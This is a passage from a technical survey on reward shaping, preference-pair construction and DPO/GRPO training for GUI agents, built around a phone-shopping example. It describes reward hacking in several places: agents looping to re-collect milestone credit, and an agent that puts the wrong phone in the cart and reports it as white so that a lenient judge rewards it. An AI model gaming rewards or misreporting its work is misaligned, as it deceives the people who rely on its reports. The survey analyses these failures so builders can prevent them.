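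CUARewardBench is a set of desktop rollouts in which people labelled key actions as good or bad. The method agreed with those labels 81.3% of the time. With two standard prompts, the same model scored 67.3% and 70.8%, and GPT-5 scored 77.7% and 74.9%. Treating the whole rollout as one segment lowered accuracy to 75.7%, and cutting it into fixed windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them gave 76.9%.

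The method did much worse on a benchmark that labels every step. It found 57.2% of the wrong steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong, so training on its scores will discourage many correct actions.

Training still improved. Shang and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward after standardising each one separately:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

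The outcome advantage is the same for every step of rollout *i*, while the process advantage compares each step with all the steps in its group of rollouts. The researchers trained and tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the same three OSWorld applications. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. SeekJudge also uses a model to score individual steps.

| Training | Chrome | Impress (slides) | Calc (spreadsheets) | Overall |
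|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further RL | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| GRPO with SeekJudge | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| GRPO with segments | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

The outcome reward alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. Scoring segments adds another 4.1 points, mostly in Chrome. Without a comparison with ADMIRE, it is unclear whether judging segments afterwards trains better agents than milestones do. Judging segments does need more computation. Scoring each rollout before starting the next cut collection from 92.3 rollouts an hour to 60.3, although scoring in the background brought it back to 87.9.

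### Small differences become large advantages

Partial credit has a side effect in GRPO. Suppose eight rollouts of the phone task all fail. Four open the product page, tap "Add to cart", choose black and tap "OK". If each subtask counts separately, they have completed three of the four and earn 0.75. The other four stop at the list of options and earn 0.50. With the divisor *n* − 1 = 7, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.134, so the advantages are

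$$\frac{0.75 - 0.625}{0.134} = +0.935, \qquad \frac{0.50 - 0.625}{0.134} = -0.935$$

Now suppose four rollouts succeed and earn 1, and four fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.535, and the advantages are again +0.935 and −0.935. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward difference, so training reinforces buying a black phone as strongly as it would buying the right one. If every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, the tap on "black" also gets the full +0.935.

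Giving partial credit a smaller weight within the reward doesn't solve this. Multiplying every reward by 0.25 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.25, so the weight cancels. The weight in *TEV* cancels this way, and so does ADMIRE's λ when every rollout in a group fails and every action is valid. Shrinking λ over time therefore reduces the influence of milestones only in groups that contain a success.

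Shang and colleagues apply their weight after standardising, so it does not cancel. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would cut the advantages to ±0.47, but they would also be ±0.47 if the gap were only 0.01. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give small gaps small effects. The advantages would then be ±0.125 in the group of failures and ±0.5 in the group with four successes.

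Gating addresses the reward itself by withholding credit for a subtask until its prerequisites are in place. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues define progress in a state *s* as

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v \min_{u\,\in\,\{v\}\,\cup\,\text{pre}(v)} c_u(s)$$

where *w<sub>v</sub>* is the weight of subtask *v*, *c<sub>u</sub>* is a score from 0 to 1 for subtask *u*, and pre(*v*) contains everything that must come before *v*. If confirming the order requires white to be selected, tapping "OK" with black selected earns nothing. All eight failures then earn 0.50, every advantage is zero, and the group no longer teaches the agent to buy the wrong phone.

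### Collecting the same credit repeatedly

An agent can also exploit a milestone reward by completing the same subtask repeatedly. Suppose each arrival at the product page gives a reward of 0.25 and finishing the task gives 1. An agent that visits the page once and finishes the task earns 1.25 from these two rewards. Another agent reaches the page in four actions, then alternates between tapping "back" and tapping the product again until it hits a 20-action limit. It arrives nine times and earns 2.25 without buying anything.

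The simplest remedy is to reward each subtask only once and record which ones have been rewarded. ADMIRE's list mostly does this, since the program moves to the next milestone after each match. In the published algorithm, however, the program stays on the last milestone, so the agent can match it repeatedly and raise *k* each time.

Rewarding a subtask only once also has a flaw, because the agent keeps the credit if it later undoes the work. For example, it could select white as required, receive the credit, then switch to black.

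Potential-based reward shaping removes both problems by paying for changes in progress. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999. A function Φ, called the potential, measures how far along each state is, and every step earns an extra reward of

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1 and a potential that is 0.25 higher on the product page, leaving costs 0.25 and returning earns it back, so the loop yields nothing. Switching from white to black also costs whatever selecting white had earned.

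The potential has to fit the task, though. If it depends on which page is open, an agent is penalized for opening the cart to verify its purchase. A potential based on the contents of the cart avoids this.

Rewarding the level of progress at every step, instead of the change in progress, again gives the agent an incentive to linger. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues tried this with a 9-billion-parameter model, and its rollouts grew longer and more often ran out of room before the agent submitted its work. ADMIRE's *k*/*K* term also rewards the level of progress, so an agent that scrolls aimlessly on the product page earns as much per step as one that moves towards the next milestone. Yet removing this term hurt performance most in the ablation. Zheng and colleagues' 20-action limit and large reward for success may curb the incentive to linger.

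### What the shaping theorem guarantees

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel along the path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once a rollout ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) whatever the agent does. This shifts every policy's expected reward from that starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

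This guarantee means that shaping gives GRPO no signal from a group of failed rollouts if GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards before comparing them. Eight failed rollouts from the same start all total −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), so their advantages remain zero. A method that learns to predict future reward from each state can still use the individual shaping rewards.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues therefore keep the final potential in the reward and accept that this changes the objective. A successful rollout still earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. But a policy that never finishes the task can earn a higher average reward than one that sometimes succeeds. For example, a policy that always completes 90% of the work but never finishes averages 0.225, while one that succeeds 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.19.

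On 18 difficult computing tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.29 with this reward but stayed at 0.25 with an outcome-only reward. Each training step also took 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7, probably because training discarded fewer groups.

Language-model training often breaks other conditions of the theorem. The potential has to be a fixed function of the state, but a screenshot may not show the state, and many builders estimate progress with a model that they keep updating. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) train web agents this way in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes subgoals for each task, and a second model learns to predict progress towards them from the current page and the earlier actions. Its predictions change as the agent trains, and they approach 1 at the end of a successful rollout,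 where the theorem requires 0. The researchers acknowledge that practical versions like theirs give up the strict guarantee to get a signal the agent can learn from.

Their 12-billion-parameter agent completed 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, compared with 35.1% for an agent trained from the same SFT model with an earlier RL method. So shaping can be useful without the guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the best possible policy, not to the policy a model will reach after a few hundred updates.

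### Milestones tied to one route

If ADMIRE's first success on the phone task uses search, its first milestone might be "search for PRODUCT". An agent that uses the catalogue instead never matches that milestone, and because the program checks the milestones in order, none of the later ones count. The agent still earns the outcome reward if it finishes the task. If it fails at the last tap, it gets no partial credit, while a search rollout that makes the same mistake gets credit for the milestones it reached. A later revision of the milestones may replace search with the catalogue, but then rollouts that use search have the same problem.

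Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that agents succeeded at the task in 79% of attempts that completed every subgoal, but only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to success, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. These figures support adding up partial credit rather than requiring every subgoal.

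Milestones should also describe results wherever possible. "The product page for the Xiaomi 14 is open" applies whether the agent used search or the catalogue, much like a reach subtask in ReachAgent. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) detects milestones from observable changes, such as a move to a page nearer the target product in a simulated shop, without annotators or a trained judge.

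ADMIRE's single ordered list can also impose an order the task does not require. If the user wants a phone and a charger, either can go into the cart first, but the list credits only one order. The prerequisites in *TEV* form a graph instead. Selecting white must come before confirming the phone, while the charger is not connected to either step.

### Attempts that are nearly right

Partial credit assumes that completing more subtasks brings the user closer to the goal. That is true when an agent selects the white phone but forgets to confirm, because the user can tap "OK". But if the agent puts the black phone in the cart, someone has to notice the mistake and remove it. If the task were to pay for the phone or send a message, an attempt with one wrong detail could be far worse than no attempt.

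The segment method detects harmful actions but scores them 0, the same as a tap that misses its button. Gating by prerequisites also has a minimum score of 0, so neither method can rank a harmful attempt below a useless one.

A builder who can read the app's data could multiply the partial credit by a check for unrequested changes, as with the reward for the final state. In the group of eight failures, the four rollouts that put a black phone in the cart would then earn 0, and the four that stopped at the options would keep their 0.50. The advantage of the black-phone rollouts would fall from +0.935 to −0.935, and the other four would get +0.935 for stopping early. Training on this group would therefore teach the agent to stop at the list of options, unless other groups contain successes that earn more.

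## Collecting preference pairs and training on them

A preference pair can correct the choice of colour more directly, by marking the tap on "white" as chosen and the tap on "black" as rejected. This doesn't require a numerical reward or a successful rollout. But a person or a program has to decide which action to reject, and a wrong decision can teach the agent to avoid a valid route.

### Deriving the DPO loss

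DPO starts from the same goal as RL with a KL penalty, which is to earn as much reward as possible without moving far from the reference policy. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, state this goal for a web agent. For a single situation *s*, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where *r* is the reward, π<sub>ref</sub> is the fixed copy of the SFT model, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Written out over all possible actions, the quantity to maximise is

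$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[r(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

*Z*(*s*) is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the quantity to maximise into *β* log *Z*(*s*) − *β* KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

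On the shop's home page, the SFT model gives search a probability of 0.6, the catalogue 0.3 and the cart 0.1. If search and the catalogue, which both lead to the phone, earn a reward of 1 and the cart earns 0, the best policy with *β* = 1 has probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. With *β* = 0.1, the cart's probability falls to about 0.000005. In both cases search stays twice as likely as the catalogue, because the two routes earn the same reward.

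The next step is to solve the definition of π\* for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

This would be hard to use by itself, since *Z*(*s*) is a sum over every action the agent could write. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, removes the difficulty. It converts two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one action to the other:

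$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)} + e^{r(s,a^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and *β* log *Z*(*s*) is the same for both actions because they belong to the same situation. It therefore cancels. Putting the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

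$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

The reward has disappeared from the formula. A builder needs only the pairs and the probabilities that the two models give to each action.

### One update in numbers

Suppose that on the list of options, the SFT model taps "white" with probability 0.30 and "black" with probability 0.40. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. An update then raises "white" to 0.50 and lowers "black" to 0.10. With *β* = 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes

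$$0.1\times\left[\ln\frac{0.50}{0.30} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.40}\right] = 0.1\times[0.511 + 1.386] = 0.190$$

and the loss falls to −log σ(0.190) = 0.603.

The agent now taps "white" five times as often as "black", up from three quarters as often, but the loss has fallen by only 0.09 because *β* is small. For the modelled preference to reach 0.9, the ratio of the two actions' probabilities has to grow by a factor of 9 if *β* = 1, but by a factor of about 3.5 billion if *β* = 0.1. With a small *β*, training on a pair therefore keeps moving the agent away from the SFT model for much longer.

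For each pair, the loss measures how much the agent has improved over the reference policy, which is the SFT model, rather than whether it already makes the right choice. If the SFT model had tapped "white" with probability 0.80 and "black" with 0.10, the loss would still have started at 0.693, and training would have pushed just as hard to widen the gap.

### When both probabilities fall

The KL penalty in the original objective covers every action, but the loss for a pair includes only the two actions in it. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen action becomes less likely, a problem known as likelihood displacement.

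| Stage | "White" (chosen) | "Black" (rejected) | All other actions | DPO loss | DPO loss + 0.5 × SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 1.295 |
| Intended update | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.603 | 0.949 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.613 | 1.418 |

In the last row the loss is almost as low as after the intended update, but the agent taps "white" less often than before training. Three quarters of the time it does something that isn't in the pair, such as tapping "blue" or pressing "OK" without choosing a colour. Dividing both probabilities by the same number doesn't change the loss, so 0.05 and 0.01 would give the same loss as 0.50 and 0.10.

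An agent writes its actions as text, and taps on neighbouring buttons may differ only in a digit or two of a coordinate. The same network weights produce both taps, so a DPO step that makes the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. If every action had its own independently adjustable score, a small step on one pair would always raise the chosen action.

One remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen action, as Chen and Yuille do with a weight of 0.5. The last column of the table includes this term, which makes the combined loss rise when both probabilities fall, so training no longer favours that outcome. On StableToolBench, a benchmark for choosing and calling software tools, removing the term during preference training cut a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 76.5% to 62.5%.

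These drops are only indirect evidence of displacement, because the researchers measured accuracy, not the probability of the chosen action. They also prove that the SFT and DPO terms initially push in compatible directions, but they assume that scores can be adjusted independently. Under that assumption, DPO's first step raises the chosen action's probability even without the SFT term, so the proof is better evidence that the SFT term is harmless than that it is necessary.

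Arka Pal and coauthors proposed a narrower remedy in 2024, DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty inside σ only when the chosen action's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 5, the loss in the last row would be 0.711, higher than before training.

Neither remedy prevents training from penalizing a valid alternative. If the catalogue is wrongly labelled as the rejected action in a pair, the DPO term lowers its probability, and an SFT term on the search icon tends to lower it further. The source of the pairs therefore matters at least as much as the loss.

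### Pairs based on what happened in a run

*Agent Q* is an early example of building preference pairs by trying several actions. At each page of a website, a language model proposes actions, which the system explores as branches of a tree. It scores each branch by combining how often the branch led to success with a language model's assessment, then pairs better and worse branches from the same page. This method raised Llama-3 70B's success rate on a real booking website from 18.6% to 81.7%, and to 95.4% when the agent could also search while carrying out the task.

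The catalogue route would score well, because branches through it reach the phone and the scoring doesn't penalize it for differing from a demonstration. But exploring a tree requires going back to try another branch, which Putta and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible on real sites. They also acknowledge that unsupervised exploration is risky where mistakes have consequences, such as in banking.

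In *UI-TARS*, annotators find the mistakes instead, by inspecting the agent's attempts at tasks on hundreds of virtual computers. At a mistaken step, they write the reasoning and action the agent should have produced, and this correction is paired with the agent's own response, which is the rejected one. They also label the next step as if the mistake had already happened. For example, if the agent meant to bookmark a web page but closed it, the chosen next action is to reopen the page.

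On OSWorld, with 15 steps per task, DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17.7% to 18.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 18.8% to 22.7%. Each score is an average over three runs. Out of 369 tasks, the smaller model solved about four more and the larger model about 14 more. *UI-TARS* gives no separate result for the recovery pairs.

Human review offers some protection for valid alternatives, because an annotator who sees the catalogue open can tell that it leads to the phone. But the instructions treat both invalid and "suboptimal" actions as errors, so a slower route could end up as the rejected action, as in ReachAgent's four-level ranking. The published procedure has no rule for routes that are equally good.

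Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, automate the search for mistakes. Their agent practises on tens of thousands of generated desktop tasks, each with a program that checks the final result. The procedure for building pairs has four steps:

1. Take a failed run and find a successful run of the same task or an equivalent one.
2. Find the first step at which the two runs take different actions although the computer is in a functionally equivalent state.
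3. Make the failed run's response the rejected one. Take the chosen response from the successful run, or have a general model write one if the runs don't line up well enough.
4. Make a second pair for the screen that follows the mistake. The rejected response carries on as if nothing had happened, and the chosen one notes the unexpected screen and plans a way to recover.

In the phone task, the second pair might reject tapping "OK" with black selected, and prefer noticing the wrong colour and tapping "white".

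DPO on these pairs added 3.2 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified for a 32-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. The previous stage, SFT on the agent's own successful runs, had added 3.1 and 3.7 points. Repeating both stages added just under 2 more points for each model. These models are much larger than most in this field, so the gains suggest that preference training can still help at that size.

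SFT on successful runs, without preference pairs, can also improve a model substantially. Three rounds of it raised the score of an earlier version of the 72-billion-parameter model by 8.1 points, using a million training samples.

The weak point in the procedure is step 2, which can reject a correct action. Suppose the failed run opens the catalogue, reaches the right phone and then wrongly chooses black, while the successful run uses search. The first difference is the tap on the catalogue, so that becomes the rejected action, and the pair does not correct the colour choice. The recovery pair makes this worse by teaching the agent to treat the catalogue page as unexpected and to abandon a working route. Xue and colleagues describe the first difference as the cause of the failure but report no check for valid alternatives.

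Their own tools could supply one. To collect examples of self-correction for SFT, they already restore a failed run to the step before its mistake and let the agent try again. A builder could instead restore the state just after the suspected mistake and let the agent continue several times. If any attempt succeeded, the action had not made the task impossible. If the agent finishes half the time from the catalogue page, there is only about a 6% chance that four attempts would all fail.

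### Pairs based on a recorded action

Restoring and replaying runs requires a live environment, but Chen and Yuille's method works with recorded screens alone. It samples four actions and uses the most probable one that differs from the recorded action as the rejected example. It converts the actions to a common form before comparing them, so differences in formatting or argument order aren't counted as mistakes.

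On the shop's home page, the method could often reject a valid action. If the model chooses search with probability 0.6, the catalogue with 0.3 and the cart with 0.1, four samples include the catalogue, a valid alternative, with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. The method then rejects the catalogue because it is more probable than the cart. It rejects the cart only when the samples include the cart but not the catalogue, which has probability 0.7⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.11. In the remaining 13% of cases, all four samples match the record and the method skips the step. So 87% of the pairs from this screen reject a correct action. With one sample instead of four, the share would be 75%, so drawing more samples to find plausible mistakes also finds more valid alternatives.

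The results are still good. The table compares three ways of training a 9-billion-parameter model. The middle row shows training with the same varied action formats as the full method but without preference pairs.

| Training | StableToolBench | Retail customer service | Web page actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.5% | 21.7% | 45.6% |
| SFT with varied formats | 92.2% | 23.8% | 52.4% |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% | 64.4% |

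Varying the formats explains most of the gain on StableToolBench, but the preference pairs seem to explain most of it in the other two columns. The customer-service benchmark scores whole tasks, so any harm there from wrongly rejecting correct actions must have been smaller than the benefit. But its tasks involve calling tools and talking to a simulated customer, and may offer fewer equivalent routes than a phone app. The web benchmark is closer to GUI work, but it scores agreement with recorded actions, so it would not show whether an agent had stopped taking other correct routes.

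An agent's typical mistakes also change as it learns, so Chen and Yuille draw new rejected actions from the current model at intervals during training. The 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score on StableToolBench after one round of this, while the 2-billion-parameter model needed several rounds and then began to get worse.

A model can also judge the candidates. Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, sampled ten responses per screen from a 2-billion-parameter UI-TARS model. GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100 in a single prompt containing the instruction, the recorded answer and all ten candidates. The researchers then formed some pairs by preferring the recorded answer to each response that scored below 80, and others by comparing the agent's responses with each other and preferring the higher-scoring one.

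| Pairs used for DPO | OSWorld, 15 steps | OSWorld, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91% | 8.83% |
| Recorded answer over low-scoring response | 9.18% | 9.01% |
| Higher-scoring response over lower | 8.46% | 8.88% |
| Both kinds | 9.33% | 8.24% |

At 15 steps, the best result is about nine more completed tasks out of 369. At 50 steps, the gain disappears. The researchers suggest that errors build up over longer runs, and also report hardware failures in some 50-step tests. The agents may have learned to be faster at tasks that the original model could complete with more time.

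The prompt has GPT-4o grade responses against the "ground truth answer", so it will probably give the catalogue a low score when the recorded action is search. The first kind of pair would then treat the catalogue as the rejected response. The second kind could treat it as the preferred one if, for example, the catalogue scored 30 and the cart 0, which is impossible with ReachAgent's pairs. But most of the agent's responses scored 0 and very few scored above 50, so the preferred response in this kind of pair is often a low-scoring one matched with one that scored even lower. Luo and colleagues don't check whether low-scoring responses would have worked.

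### Comparing an action or the reasoning as well

Many agents write their reasoning before the action, so the builder has to decide whether the preference pair covers both. In *EvoCUA*, the loss covers both the reasoning and the action. *Agent Q* also includes the agent's initial plan and its explanation of each command. The probability of such a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so long reasoning can affect it more than a short action does.

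Rejecting the whole response causes trouble when the reasoning is right and the action is wrong. If the agent writes that it needs to select white and then taps "black", the rejection lowers the probability of both the correct reasoning and the wrong tap.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, address this within GRPO. A program looks for responses that state the recorded action as the plan but carry out a different one. For these responses, training does two extra things:

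- It builds a pair with the agent's own reasoning in both halves. The recorded action is the chosen ending and the agent's action is the rejected one. Only the action tokens count in the comparison.
- It removes any negative GRPO update from the words that state the plan, while leaving the update on the wrong action in place.

The researchers added the parts one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model. The last column shows agreement, measured on recorded phone screens as the share of responses whose action carried out the stated plan.

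| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | Plan and action agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 60.3% | 40.9% | 83.7% |
| … with pairs for all mismatched actions | 61.2% | 41.2% | 80.0% |
| … with pairs only where the plan was right | 62.9% | 42.6% | 86.4% |
| … and protection for the plan | 69.0% | 44.2% | 89.7% |

The second row shows a problem that can arise with valid alternatives. Suppose the agent plans to open the catalogue and does so, but the recorded action is a tap on the search icon. If every mismatch produces a pair, the preferred response combines the agent's reasoning with the recorded tap. This trains the agent to contradict its own plan, which may be one reason why agreement fell. Limiting the pairs to plans that match the record excludes this case, and agreement rose above that of GRPO alone.

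Protecting the plan accounts for most of the improvement on phones. The pairs in the third row gained three AndroidWorld tasks, and the protection gained another seven. The effect of the pairs shows more clearly in a separate test on 23 screens where the GRPO model had stated a valid plan but launched an app instead. Given the same reasoning again, the GRPO model chose the right action on 13 screens, and the version in the third row did so on all 23. The test favours the newer models because the screens were selected from the GRPO model's failures.

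Cai and colleagues say that their preference pairs may leave out valid alternative actions because each screen has only one reference action. Training on the pairs doesn't penalize any alternatives left out, but the underlying GRPO reward still scores them as mistakes.

### Comparing whole paths

A pair can also consist of two complete paths. This avoids having to locate the mistake, but it applies the penalty to every step of the failed path. If one of nine actions in that path is wrong, DPO also lowers the probability of the eight sensible ones, except where the chosen path contains the same actions and offsets the effect.

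Chen and Yuille tested a method of this kind, which compares successful and failed runs. On the customer-service tasks, it scored 6 to 7 points lower than their single-step method for the two smaller models. Across three random seeds, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 20.9% with this method (standard deviation 11.8 points) and 41.4% with the single-step method (standard deviation 3.5 points).

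Paths of different lengths add another problem. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines it through users' attitudes to privacy. Two users may both want the white phone in the cart, but one accepts the app's default settings, while the other turns off personalised advertising first and logs out at the end. Both paths are valid, and the better one depends on the user.

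For each of 151 phone tasks, the researchers recorded the paths annotators took when playing a privacy-first user and a utility-first user. The agent's input includes which user it is serving, so the same path is the chosen example for one user and the rejected example for the other. This deliberately rejects valid paths, which does no harm as long as the agent learns to base its choice on the user.

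To compare the paths step by step, the researchers insert a placeholder called "no_action" wherever the shorter path lacks a step. In the example, the nine-action path needs two placeholders to match the eleven-action one. When the utility-first path is chosen, ordinary DPO would train the agent to prefer "no_action" to logging out, so it could learn to output a placeholder that does nothing. The nine shared steps carry no information about privacy, and small differences in where the annotators tapped add noise.

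Another difficulty is that *Z*(*s*) cancels out of the loss only if both actions belong to the same situation. Once two paths have split, their third actions, for example, may belong to different screens. Comparing whole paths from the same starting screen avoids this if the app always responds the same way, but Xue and colleagues note that delays and small rendering differences can make identical actions lead to different screens.

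The method of Lin and colleagues, TIPO, changes the step-by-step loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log\sigma\big(m_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t\big)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, calculated for step *t*. The gate *m<sub>t</sub>* is 0 if the chosen step is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. A set of rules scores how well each action fits the user's attitude to privacy, and the weight *α<sub>t</sub>*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is larger when the two actions' scores differ more. A neutral step gets a weight of 0, so it has no effect on training.

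The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model. The scores compare the agent's protective actions (such as refusing a permission) and convenience actions (such as accepting tracking) with those in the reference paths.

| Training | Privacy-first user: protective (higher is better) | Privacy-first user: convenience (lower is better) | Utility-first user: convenience (higher is better) | Utility-first user: protective (lower is better) |
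|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 14.8 | 35.7 | 46.7 |
| TIPO | 42.9 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 15.7 |

For privacy-first users, DPO reduced both the unwanted actions and the wanted ones, which is what likelihood displacement would produce. For utility-first users, the unwanted protective actions became more common, so displacement can't be the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to the placeholders and the neutral steps, but they did not measure the actions' probabilities.

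TIPO improved on SFT in all four columns. Its step accuracy was about 65%, almost the same as with SFT or DPO, so the agent's behaviour changed while it followed the reference paths about as accurately. The test set is small, however. In a separate test of whether the agent clearly behaves differently for two users on the same task, TIPO scored 66.7% and SFT 59.3%. These percentages fit a test set of 27 tasks, in which case the difference would be two tasks.

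Collecting paths for different users also changes which paths count as mistakes. An annotator who rejects opening the cart to check the purchase may simply prefer speed. Unless the input describes the user, training would teach the agent to apply that preference to everyone.

### "Preference optimisation" without pairs

*LPO* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls its method location preference optimisation, but the method trains with GRPO and stores no preference pairs. The paper expands GRPO as "Group Relative Preference Optimization", although the P normally stands for "policy".

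The reward multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 − *d*/1000 if the action's type matches that of the recorded action, where *d* is its distance from the recorded position, and 0 otherwise. The second is the entropy of the pixels in the area the agent taps, relative to the busiest part of the screen. Entropy is high where brightness varies a lot, such as around text and icons. On a set of recorded web tasks, training with this reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's step accuracy from 38.2% after SFT to 49.5%. The best of three earlier rewards reached 46.6%.

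As in *HiconAgent*, the position score doesn't depend on whether a tap leads to the phone. The entropy term gives little credit for tapping empty space, even when that is the right action, such as tapping outside a pop-up to close it.

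## Errors and exploits in the reward

Preference pairs and rewards both depend on judging which attempts were good. In live training, this judgment usually comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an attempt completed the task. If the task is to put a white phone in the cart, a false rejection withholds the reward from an attempt that did so, and a false acceptance rewards an attempt that did not. Reward hacking begins when the agent learns to produce failed attempts that the verifier accepts.

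### Telling the failures apart

The training reward can't reveal these problems because it comes from the same verifier. The builder also needs a trusted measure of success that isn't used in training, such as human labels on a sample of attempts.

| Failure | Training curves | Sampled rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | Reward stays below trusted success | Successes with no reward, often by the same route |
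| False acceptance | Reward stays above trusted success, but both can rise | Assorted failures with full reward |
| Reward hacking | Reward rises while trusted success stalls or falls | A growing share of rewarded failures that use the same trick |

Exact matching causes very many false rejections. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained with a one-path reward also got stuck more often, ending 144 test episodes in a loop, compared with 109 for the agent trained with the full goal check.

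False rejections seem to do much less harm in single-click tasks than in long ones. The usual reward for single-click tasks accepts only clicks inside a marked box, although a click outside it can have the same effect. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared this reward with one based on what the click did. Differences between the two of up to 1.42 points in single training runs reversed with another random seed, so the wrongly rejected clicks acted like noise that averages out. In a long task, by contrast, a verifier that always rejects the catalogue leaves a whole correct route unrewarded.

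False acceptances can also stay steady without turning into reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, or a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weak verifier, training reward diverged from the panel's scores, and performance peaked at step 200. With the strong verifier, reward and panel scores rose together until the end of training. The whole panel still rejected 15–28% of what the strong verifier newly credited, but that share did not grow.

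### When half the rewarded attempts are failures

Suppose 10% of rollouts succeed, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Half of the rewarded rollouts are failures, although the judge is right 90% of the time. In general, the share of accepted rollouts that really succeeded, called precision, is

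$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the agent's success rate, *s* is the share of successes the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of failures it accepts. If the agent succeeded half the time, precision would be 90%. At a success rate of 1%, it would be 8%.

Reducing false acceptances therefore matters most for a weak agent. In the example, halving *f* to 5% would raise precision from 50% to 67%, while accepting every success would raise it only to 53%.

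Training can still work when the judge's precision is 50%. A success earns an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1. In a large group with a mean reward of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.384, GRPO gives successes an average advantage of +1.87 and failures −0.21. Small groups are noisier. If all eight rollouts fail, there is a 57% chance that the judge accepts at least one, and a single accepted failure gets an advantage of +2.47.

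The judge's errors are more dangerous when they favour a particular behaviour. Suppose it accepts 95% of attempts in which the agent puts the black phone in the cart and reports that it is white. This failure then earns a higher average reward than a real success, so training will reinforce it.

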